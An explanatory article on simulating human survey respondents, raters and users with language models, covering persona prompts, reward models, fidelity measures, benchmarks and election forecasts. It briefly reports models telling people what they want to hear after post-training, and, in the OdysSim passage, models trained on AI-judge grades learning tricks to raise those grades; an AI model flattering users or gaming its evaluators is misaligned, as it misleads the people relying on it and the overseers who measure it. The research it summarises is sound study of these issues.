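# Simulating human preferences and judgments with language models

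## What is a simulated respondent, rater or user?

A simulated respondent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answers questions in place of a person. Social scientists, polling firms, marketers and AI developers now use these models to fill in surveys, take part in experiments, label texts, judge the output of other AI systems and play the user in test conversations. The model may stand for an electorate, a group within it, or one real person.

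In an early example, *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) turned one real participant's record from the 2016 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, into an interview transcript. The interviewee is a 29-year-old white man with a high school education. The American flag makes him feel "extremely good". He talks about politics with family and friends, calls himself a strong Republican and voted for Donald Trump. The transcript ends just after the interviewer asks whether he ever attends religious services. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, continued the text with "yes", though it might have written "no" on another run.

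A persona prompt, such as the description of the man, tells a language model which person or kind of person to answer as. With one prompt for each survey participant, a researcher gets a silicon sample, a set of simulated respondents. Argyle and colleagues built more than 50,000 interview-style prompts from 4,270 participants, each time leaving out a different answer for the model to supply.

Persona prompts vary widely. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) used lines as short as "You are a socialist". *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used a prompt with 14 blanks, including job, religion, household language and parents' education, and filled them in for each of 2,012 Singaporeans. The prompt also described a visit from a researcher in 2020. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues,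 2025) kept a first-person biography but told the model that it was a political scientist predicting the answer. Predicting a voter's answer seems to be a different task from answering as the voter, though researchers use the same name for both.

### Why a text predictor might know how people answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next:

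$$p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is more likely than "bananas" to follow "Can you come", but less likely to follow "Can you eat". The program writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the program predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of existing text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers (175 billion in GPT-3) to make the actual next token slightly more probable.

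In much of the training text, people argue, complain, shop and explain how they voted, often with clues to who they are. A model can better predict how a post beginning "As a lifelong union member" continues if it has learned what union members tend to write. Horton and colleagues distinguish this latent record of everyday reasoning from the published findings of social science, which are also in the training text. Those findings may make a simulation more realistic, but they also make it harder to trust, because a model that has memorized a famous experiment can reproduce the result without being able to predict anything new. The presence of a test's human results in the training data is called contamination.

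Argyle and colleagues proposed that a language model contains many biases, for and against every sort of group, and that the right context selects those of a particular kind of person. Critics of biased AI had usually treated a model's bias as a single tilt that developers should correct. Argyle and colleagues defined "algorithmic fidelity" as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in real groups of people. They set four criteria for a model to meet, none with a numerical threshold: readers cannot tell its answers from human ones; readers can infer the persona from the answers; the answers follow naturally from the prompt in form and content; and the links between traits, views and behavior match those in human data.

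Even a model with high fidelity would give a skewed picture if a researcher simply asked it what people think, because the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. The remedy that Argyle and colleagues proposed, and named silicon sampling, is to take the mix of people from a proper survey and only the answers from the model. With V for an answer and B for a backstory:

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\, P(B)$$

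The survey supplies P(B), the share of the population with each backstory, and the model supplies P(V | B), the probability of the answer given the backstory. Suppose young people wrote 70 percent of the training text but make up 40 percent of the population, and the model gives them a 60 percent chance of saying yes and old people a 20 percent chance. Weighting the two groups by their share of the training text gives an estimate of 48 percent yes, while weighting them by their share of the population gives 36 percent. This correction changes how much each group counts but doesn't fix the model's errors about what old people think, so the method depends on the model getting P(V | B) right.

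Horton and colleagues arrived at a similar idea from economics. Economists have long deduced what *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person with stated preferences who behaves rationally, would do. A language model can serve as a *Homo silicus*. The researcher gives it preferences, information and a situation, and runs it to see what it does. On this view, a simulation is closer to theory than to an experiment, and its results still need to be confirmed with real people. Argyle and colleagues went further, arguing that once researchers have established a model's fidelity for a topic, they can use it before they have human data, or where they have none. Much of the later dispute is about how far researchers can rely on a model without human data.

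### Post-training and the reward model

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text. Given a question, it may well write more questions instead of answering. Argyle and colleagues used a GPT-3 model of this kind, so a transcript with a gap at the end suited it. Most later studies use assistants, which are models that have had further training, called post-training. Developers train the model first on examples of good answers, then on preferences.

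The preference step starts with comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same request, and an annotator, meaning a person or model that assigns labels or ratings, marks the better one. From many such verdicts the developers train a separate model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. Annotators never supplied any numbers, only winners, so the training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

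$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the scores are equal, A has an even chance of being chosen. If A leads by one point, annotators should choose it about 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 5 has no meaning by itself.

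The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Usually a penalty discourages the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point. Some methods skip the separate reward model but use the same comparisons and formula.

A reward model is therefore already a simulated rater, since it predicts which answer annotators would have picked in cases they never saw. It also combines different annotators' preferences into a single score. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A and 40 percent prefer B, the formula scores A only 0.4 points higher, but an assistant strongly optimized for this score will produce A much more than 60 percent of the time, so the minority's preference is mostly lost.

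Post-training rewards answers that are helpful, polite and careful. This suits an assistant but makes it harder to simulate real survey respondents, who are often none of these. One reason for skepticism listed in Gligorić's slides on survey production, *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, is that language models give answers people want to hear. A persona prompt may only partly suppress these habits.

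### Sampling a reply or reading the probabilities

One of the two basic ways to get an answer from a model is to let it write. The program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the researcher records the reply as the simulated respondent's answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Low values favor the most likely tokens, and at zero the program always picks the most likely one. Because a single reply depends partly on chance, researchers often generate several. Lam and colleagues, for example, generated 30 surrogates for every Singaporean in their survey.

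The other way is to read the model's probabilities for the next token instead of having it write an answer. In their study of presidential votes, Argyle and colleagues ended each backstory with "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the next token. They added up the probabilities of "Trump", "trump", "Donald" and other variants, did the same for Hillary Clinton, ignored everything else, and rescaled the two totals to sum to one. If the Trump variants totaled 0.30 and the Clinton variants 0.20, the persona would count as 60 percent likely to vote for Trump.

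At that 60 percent probability, ten sampled replies would include about six votes for Trump and four for Clinton. If a researcher always keeps the most likely answer instead, all ten votes go to Trump. This removes the disagreement among people of that description from the data before anyone has checked whether the model's probabilities reflected it.

Reading probabilities also has practical problems. Some companies reveal only part of the list of probabilities; Ahnert and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface returns the top 20 tokens. A model may also begin with "My answer is", in which case the probabilities for the first token have little to do with its eventual choice. Researchers can instead restrict the model to the permitted options, ask it to state a percentage for each, or let it write freely and have a model sort the text into an option afterwards. *Answering the persona, not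 the person* (2026) describes a variant for market research that compares the free text with reference statements and converts the similarities into a distribution of ratings.

The choice of method affects how well simulated answers match those of real people. Ahnert and colleagues found significant differences among eight such methods, using 32 million simulated responses from ten models to four political surveys. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) adds other decisions that researchers must make: which model to use, what temperature or how much reasoning, how much demographic detail to include, and how to present the items of a scale. Researchers must also decide whether to ask each survey question in a fresh session or the entire questionnaire at once, which Lam and colleagues call slow and fast sampling. They found that 66 of 75 preprints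 used slow sampling, with few if any giving a reason. In their own study, slow sampling cost about 604 dollars and fast sampling 302, for 60,360 simulated respondents each. Two teams using the same model and personas can therefore get different results without either making a mistake.

### Who is simulated, and for what

Simulation was originally applied to populations and groups, where only the overall pattern has to be right, such as the share of people who give each answer or the gap between men and women. The least controversial purpose is preparing for studies with real people. Gligorić, who says a four-week survey costs 20,000 dollars, suggests first trying several wordings of a question about eating fruit on simulated respondents to catch ambiguities. Horton and colleagues use simulation to explore variations on existing studies. A classic survey asked whether a hardware store acts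 fairly when it raises the price of snow shovels from 15 to 20 dollars after a storm, and they also tried 16, 40 and 100 dollars, each with personas from socialist to libertarian. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) mentions other attractions, including access to elites, rare subgroups and historical settings, and the absence of respondent fatigue.

Others publish the simulated answers as findings. The New Statesman (2026) reports that in March 2026 the news site Axios cited a statistic that most people trust their doctors and nurses, which came from Aaru, a New York start-up that questions AI-generated personas instead of people. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) notes that the field now has several sought-after start-ups and hundreds of papers, but is "still confused why anyone thinks this is a good idea". More usefully, Recht distinguishes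 measuring from forecasting. Forecasters don't have to talk to voters to predict an election, and a model is as legitimate a tool for that as any other. But when a poll claims to measure what people think today, it is much less clear what a simulated answer would measure.

Simulating a single person is harder than simulating a group. A digital twin is a simulation of a real, identified person, built from their interviews or earlier answers. For example, in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a Taiwanese respondent's answers to 28 survey questions and asked for the same person's answers to 14 others. Argyle and colleagues said they were not trying to simulate individuals. They used real people's details in their prompts but expected only the totals to match, because two people with the same backstory can vote differently.

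Simulated raters instead assess material they are given. A model may label thousands of posts as hostile or harmless for a research project, work that paid annotators used to do. A model acting as an AI judge compares two answers from AI systems and predicts which one people would prefer. Developers use such judges to test assistants and to supply the comparisons used to train reward models. The second use creates circularity, meaning that the "human preference" that shapes the next assistant is itself a model's guess.

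A simulated user is a language model that exchanges messages with an assistant that developers want to train or test. It has a persona and usually a goal, such as changing a booking or understanding a homework problem. Each message it writes responds to the assistant's last one rather than to a fixed questionnaire, so if its first message is slightly too patient or too articulate, the rest of the conversation can develop differently than it would with a real user.

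## How is the fidelity of a simulation measured?

Fidelity is how closely simulated answers match those of the people they stand for, and the same simulator can score well on one measure of it and badly on another. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer yes to a yes-or-no question. A simulator that answers yes for everybody has an accuracy of 60 percent, but it overestimates the share of yes answers by 40 points. Another simulator uses no information about the person and answers yes at random 60 percent of the time. Its expected accuracy is only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but its expected share of yes answers is exactly right, though a single run of 100 answers will typically be off by four or five points.

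The simulator that left out the minority's answers scores higher on accuracy. Researchers call this loss of variety within a group "flattening". When a model can't predict which people will say no, it maximizes accuracy by giving everyone the most likely answer, so a team that chooses models or prompts by accuracy will tend to choose flatter ones. The conflict between accuracy and variety shrinks as a simulator gets better at telling people apart, and one that got all 100 people right would also get the total right.

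### Scoring individuals

Individual accuracy is the share of answers that match exactly. On a rating scale that seems harsh, since a 6 is a decent guess for someone who answered 5, so many studies give partial credit. With $y_i$ for person i's answer, $\hat y_i$ for the simulated one and n people,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\hat y_i - y_i|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

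On a scale from 1 to 7, a simulator that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The formula gives even bad simulators fairly high scores. If real answers are spread evenly over a continuous scale, a program that always picks the midpoint scores 0.75 on average. Random answers scored 0.629 in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which tested digital twins on 164 outcomes.

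An average can also hide which people the simulator gets wrong. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, fill in a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote a set of Facebook posts. The models did better for people with middling scores, and their answers for people with extreme scores often stayed close to central values.

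People don't repeat their own answers perfectly either, which is the reason for normalized accuracy:

$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the simulation}}{\text{accuracy of people repeating their own answers}}$$

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset for building digital twins of more than 2,000 Americans, reports that people repeated their own answers with 81.72 percent accuracy. The twins reached about 72 percent, which is 88 percent of the human figure. This ratio adjusts for human inconsistency, but not for questions whose answers anyone could guess. It can also exceed 100 percent. For example, someone who says yes at random with 80 percent probability will agree with themselves 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a simulator that always predicts yes will be right 80 percent of the time.

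Correlation across people is a better test of whether a simulator tells individuals apart. For one question,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. The simulator that says yes at random has an expected correlation of zero, and the one that always says yes has none at all, because its answers never vary. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 0.748, which sounds respectable, and an average correlation of 0.197, which doesn't. Correlation has its own blind spot: a twin that is always exactly two points too low gets a perfect 1.

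Some studies instead correlate one person's answers with the twin's across many questions. A high correlation is much easier to get this way. Nearly everyone rates family as more important than politics, for example, so even a generic respondent's answers will correlate well with most people's.

### Scoring populations

When only the totals matter, there is no need to pair each simulated person with a real one. It is enough to compare answer distributions, meaning the share of respondents who give each possible answer. If $p_k$ is the share of real people who choose option k and $q_k$ the simulated share, the total variation distance is

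$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

This is the share of simulated answers that would have to change for the distributions to match, 0.40 for the simulator that always says yes. It ignores the order of the options. If every real person picks 5 on a five-point scale, a simulator that always picks 4 and one that always picks 1 both get the worst possible distance, 1. The Wasserstein or earth mover's distance takes account of how far the answers have to move:

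$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

Here K is the number of options, and $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares who choose option k or a lower one. The simulator that picks 4 is now one step away, and the one that picks 1 is four steps away. This distance suits ratings but is meaningless for options without an order, such as religions. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) reports both distances.

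The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with $m_k$, the average of the two:

$$JS = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common, and it too ignores the order of the answers. Some researchers report its square root instead. The simulator that always says yes gets 0.24 on the divergence and 0.49 on the square root. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the divergence and *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) uses the square root, but both abbreviate their measure to JSD.

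A direct check for flattening is to divide the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers, $\sigma_{\text{sim}}/\sigma_{\text{human}}$. The simulator that always answers yes scores 0, and a score of 1 means the simulated answers are as spread out as the human ones. The ratio can be 1 even if the simulated answers are pure noise or have the wrong average, so studies usually also report the error in the average, measured in human standard deviations.

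All of these measures take one question at a time. Survey researchers also care about how answers go together, such as whether people who distrust banks also distrust the press. To test whether a simulation reproduces these patterns, researchers compute the correlation between every pair of questions for the humans and for the simulation, then compare the two sets of correlations. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5, reports that the average strength of these correlations was 0.12 among real Americans and 0.36 among simulations built from their demographics, meaning that the real people's answers were much less consistent with one another.

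A simulation can improve on one measure without improving on others. Jia and colleagues had GPT-5.4 predict answers from a Dutch survey panel, first with no information about the respondents and then with a profile and relevant earlier answers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence improved greatly, from 0.530 to 0.306, but exact matches rose only from 47.8 to 53.1 percent. They also sorted the real and the simulated respondents into clusters of similar people. Agreement between the real and simulated clusters was 0.011 without the added information and 0.000 with it, on an index where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means chance.

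### The respondent coverage gap

A silicon sample could match every answer distribution and still consist of people who don't exist. Shuffle each column of a survey spreadsheet separately and the totals stay the same, but the rows may now include devout atheists. Kumagae and Kaneko's respondent coverage gap compares the rows. The calculation has five steps:

1. Treat each respondent's full set of answers as one point.
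2. Define the distance between two respondents as their average difference over the questions both answered. On an ordered question the difference is the gap divided by the range. On an unordered one it is 0 for the same answer and 1 for different answers.
3. For each real person, find the nearest simulated person and record the distance.
4. Take the 95th percentile of these distances. This captures how badly the simulation covers the people it covers worst, without letting a few oddballs decide the result.
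5. Divide by the same percentile for the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person.

With H for the human set, G for the generated set and $d^{95}$ for the 95th percentile,

$$\text{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{H \to G}}{d^{95}_{H \to H}} \qquad\qquad \text{OSR} = \frac{d^{95}_{G \to H}}{d^{95}_{H \to H}}$$

The second formula, the off-support ratio, uses the distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one. Another human sample should score about 1 on both measures. A coverage gap above 1 means that some real people have no close counterpart in the simulation. If the off-support ratio is also above 1, the simulation contains people unlike anyone in the survey. If it is below 1, the simulated people cluster around common types.

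Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions from each of two surveys of US residents: the World Values Survey (WVS), with 2,594 respondents, and the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES), with 5,453. They formed hundreds of groups defined by up to eight shared attributes, such as women in their thirties, and simulated 100 respondents per group with each of six models: GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B. For comparison, they built three statistical generators. The first draws each answer independently from the group's human answer distribution. The second, a latent class model, divides the group into two types of respondent and draws answers independently within each type. The third, a Gaussian copula, reproduces both the group's answer distributions and how answers to pairs of questions vary together.

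| Source of respondents | Coverage gap, WVS | Coverage gap, ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Latent class model | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Six language models, answer distributions corrected | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |
| Independent draws | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, even though independent draws ignore every connection between one answer and another. The comparison favored the statistical generators, though, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the human answers in each group, including those of the people they then used for the test, while the language models got only the attributes. When they fitted the generators to 100 separate people from the same group instead, the ranking held, except that Llama tied with independent draws on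 the ANES. The generators' advantage therefore didn't come only from being fitted to the test answers, but they did need real answers from the group, which someone hoping to avoid a survey wouldn't have.

The language models do better in the table's corrected row, for which Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers to each question until their distribution matched the human one. All six models then beat independent draws. This suggests that the models capture something about which answers go together, but that errors in the distribution of answers to each question hide it.

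The models failed in different ways. On the ANES, off-support ratios ranged from 0.838 for Gemini Flash-Lite, whose simulated people clustered around common types, to 1.213 for Qwen, whose simulated people were unlike the real ones. Larger models mostly did better. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched independent draws on the ANES, but no model beat the copula under any setting.

Older measures miss most of this. Williams and colleagues proposed a score that averages the answers within each group and checks how these averages correlate across groups. On the WVS, independent draws scored 0.994 out of 1, practically the same as a second human sample, because shuffling answers within a group doesn't change the group's averages.

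### What a score has to beat

A score means little without a simple baseline to compare it with. Park and colleagues measured how often various methods pick the same answer as a real participant on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US study. The last column shows each method's accuracy divided by how consistently the participants gave the same answers two weeks apart.

| Method | Accuracy | Normalized |
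|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Language model given demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Boosted decision trees | 72.6% | 91% |
| Language model given interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| Model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A company could advertise its demographic personas as 76 percent as accurate as people themselves, even though giving everyone the same answer achieves 75 percent. The decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, nearly match the language model that had the interview and survey. However, the trees learned from other participants' answers to the same question, which the language model didn't need.

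Each baseline rules out a different explanation for a good score. A simulator that beats chance has some predictive ability. If it beats the most common answer, or the same model given no information about the person, then personal details contribute to its accuracy. If it beats a model given only demographics, it is using information about the person beyond their demographic group. Peng and colleagues' twins, which had each person's answers to more than 500 questions, had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given 14 demographic facts and 0.734 for one given no personal information. The additional data barely improved accuracy, but it raised the correlation across people from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197.

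A population needs a human ceiling too, because two samples of real people never match exactly. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) builds both ends into one score:

$$S = 100\,\frac{D_{\text{reference}} - D_{\text{simulation}}}{D_{\text{reference}} - D_{\text{human}}}$$

Each D is a Wasserstein distance from the human results. An uninformed simulation scores 0, and a simulation as close to the human results as another human sample of the same size scores 100.

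For experiments, the precision of the human study limits how closely a simulation can be shown to match the true effect. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) puts the limit at 1.645 times the human study's standard error. If a message shifted opinion by 5 points with a standard error of 2, the limit is 3.3 points, so no simulation could be shown to be within 3 points of the true effect. If the researcher instead accepts anything within 9 points, a program that always predicts no effect will pass. Another standard is whether simulated answers would let a study use fewer human participants, which *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) calls statistical substitutability.

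### Ruling out contamination

A model may beat every baseline because its training data included the human results, which is hard to check because most developers don't publish that data. Researchers can ask the model to identify a study, but even if it can't give the title, the study's results may still have influenced its answers.

Testing on results the model cannot have seen is safer. Peng and colleagues invited back the people on whom the *Twin-2K-500* twins were based for 19 new studies, some with newly designed materials, and registered the outcomes in advance. Unpublished studies also work, as long as their results didn't appear in a talk or working paper.

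Researchers can also freeze their predictions before the human answers exist, as some did with forecasts of the 2026 US Senate races. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test of this kind on 22 questions from a 2026 survey. The simulation ranked the questions' average answers fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But its answers varied less than those of real respondents, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10, and the simulated and human distributions differed significantly on 20 of the 22 questions. A frozen prediction can still draw on earlier rounds of the same survey, so the previous round's result belongs among the baselines. Park and colleagues found that the most common answers from the public 2022 General Social Survey predicted their participants' answers with 56.3 percent accuracy.

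A cutoff date doesn't always keep test answers from the model. Jia and colleagues built their personas from answers given before 2023 and tested them on later ones. This keeps the test answers out of the prompt, but doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 saw them in training. The prompt can also contain answers. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with their interview, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions. Using those answers may be legitimate, since people do reveal their views when they talk, but it is easier than predicting an opinion the person never mentioned.

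### Benchmarks across many datasets

Results from a single survey may not carry over to another, so several teams have built benchmarks that put many models through the same collection of tests. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. The model predicts how a group's answers divide among the options. If P is the human distribution, Q the prediction and U an even split among the options, the score is

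$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{TV(P,Q)}{TV(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. In the 60/40 example, an even split is only 10 points off, so the simulator that always answers yes scores −300. (Hu and colleagues actually divide by the average for the whole dataset, which prevents such extremes.) The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. The leading models did best on ordinary opinion questions, but they often did worse than an even split on conspiracy beliefs, Machiavellianism and humor.

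Hu and colleagues argue that contamination is a limited problem because the model has to predict a whole distribution of answers. This argument is weaker for public polls, because their published tables contain those distributions. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score above 40.8.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 newer models on economic games, a personality questionnaire and related tasks, and scores their predictions of individuals and of distributions separately. Claude Opus 5 came first for individuals and third for distributions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came second for individuals and first for distributions. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, came 18th for individuals but second for distributions, which is the 60/40 problem on a large scale. Its answers had 93 percent of the human standard deviation, compared with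 53 to 70 percent for the leading general-purpose models. Even the best model's Wasserstein distance on the average task was 4.6 times what Huang and colleagues estimated for a new human sample.

General capability is an unreliable guide to fidelity. On SimBench, larger models did better, and scores correlated closely with scores on a test of academic knowledge. But *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports that on 15 social science studies, three frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5, distorted the answer distributions more than a smaller Qwen model did. In one study, all three gave identical answers within an experimental condition. The task may explain the difference. SimBench asks assistants to state percentages, and a model can correctly estimate that 40 percent of people say no but never say no when it plays one of them.

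*OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond surveys, with 23 tasks that include conversation, role-play and guessing what someone believes. An open 8-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues trained on human interactions was best or tied for best on eight tasks, more than any single frontier model. But AI judges grade some of the tasks, and Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on such grades learned tricks to raise them. A high score on those tasks may show only that another model rated the output as convincingly human.

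## How closely do simulated samples match opinion surveys?

On questions that pollsters ask constantly, such as whether Americans approve of their president, a good simulated sample can be about as accurate as a real poll of 1,000 people. On less familiar questions, it often misses by ten percentage points or more. Simulated samples also tend to be less accurate for subgroups than for the whole population. Signs of this pattern appeared in the earliest tests.

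### The first comparisons

Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 simulate how participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES) voted for president in 2012, 2016 and 2020. Later accounts of the result disagree. Sleegers, in *AI-generated survey data*, gives a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94, while Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* puts it at 90 percent of votes matched. These are different quantities. The correlation is a tetrachoric one, which treats each vote as the visible sign of a hidden leaning, from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican, and estimates how closely the simulated and real leanings go together. If leanings follow a bell curve and the vote splits evenly, a correlation of r implies that the share of matching votes is

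$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.90 works out to about 86 percent of votes predicted correctly, and 0.94 to about 89 percent, or one wrong vote in nine. These figures are close to the 85 to 89 percent that Argyle and colleagues counted.

The backstories also included each person's party and ideology, from which anyone could guess most Americans' votes. Sleegers notes that the method failed for independents, who lack this clue. In the method's favor, the correlation was highest for 2020, and GPT-3 can't have memorized that year's results because its training text ended in 2019.

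*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center survey questions with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Without a persona, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group didn't remove the mismatch. Post-training increased it, and one post-trained model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent.

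Some of these apparent opinions may be products of the question format. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models, again without personas. Many of the answers depended on the order and labels of the options. For example, models tended to choose whichever option was labeled A. When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel out this bias, the answers moved toward an even split, whatever the model's size.

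This undermines comparisons of which group a model resembles. Suppose a model's answers to a yes-or-no question split 50/50 when the answer options are shuffled, while one group of people splits 52/48 and another 80/20. The model will seem to represent the first group well and the second badly, even if it has no information about either. Personas give a model more information, but the order of that information can also affect its answers. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that reordering the facts about respondents, without changing the facts or the question wording, could move the overall result by ten points or more.

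*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee et al., 2024) used personas to have ChatGPT answer as participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. It rated 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to the human ones, but the simulated ratings varied too little from person to person, and the relationships within the data were often wrong. These relationships are measured with regression coefficients, which estimate, for example, how much warmer older people feel toward a group when other traits are equal. About 48 percent of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of these had the opposite sign. The low variation also shrinks the margins of error, which makes false relationships look certain.

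Bisbee and colleagues also got significantly different results from the same prompt over three months. A company can change a model without changing its name, so another researcher may not be able to repeat a simulated survey even with the original prompts. The problem with relationships also appears in models other than ChatGPT. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions and concluded that synthetic personas misrepresent how people's attitudes relate to one another.

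### The 2026 US elections

Verasight, a US survey company, tested simulated voters on 14 competitive Senate races in 2026. For each state, it drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million voter types, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 party identification figures. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then estimated each persona's probability of voting for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election, so the model could not have seen the results in training. It later compared the forecasts, and the polling averages from the day it froze them, with preliminary returns.

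| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this outcome. But it documented its method publicly, and the forecasts came before the votes.

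The typical error has two parts, a lean that all the races share and misses that vary from race to race. Their squares add up to the square of the total:

$$8.3^2 \approx 5.7^2 + 6.0^2 \qquad\qquad 6.4^2 \approx 3.8^2 + 5.1^2$$

Without the shared lean, the errors would have been much closer, at about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. With only 14 races, a difference of this size could easily be luck. The simulation's main disadvantage was its stronger Republican lean, possibly because Verasight had tied its simulated voters to the 2024 election, which Donald Trump won. The result is respectable for a method that interviews nobody about the race, but it isn't independent of polling, since the personas relied on Pew's surveys of real people. Elections may also be about the easiest case, and Verasight calls them "arguably a best-case scenario for the method".

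Another simulation of the same elections leaned the other way, toward the Democrats. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) based its personas on research into how people answer survey questions. Each had a biography and memories of important events, and some also saw news. The language model went through the steps of deciding whether to vote and for whom, and a statistical model turned the answers into national and district estimates for the House of Representatives. The Democrats led by 18.7 points in the simulation, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic traits had favored the Democrats less, so the additions moved the estimate in the right direction but much too far.

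Polling averages can also be wrong, and Verasight found that Senate polls had leaned Republican by 3.8 points. But even if the House polls leaned Republican by as much, the simulated Democratic lead would still be about six points too large. So two teams simulated the same electorate in the same year and erred in opposite directions, which suggests that no standard correction for political bias will work. Each design would need its own correction, estimated from real polls or past results.

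### Outside the United States

American elections are unusually easy to simulate because most voters choose between two parties, and party identification alone predicts most of their choices. *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on voting in Germany, where several parties compete, using personas based on participants in a survey of the 2017 federal election. The model predicted too many votes for the Greens and the Left. It captured how typical partisans vote but missed the mix of reasons behind other people's votes.

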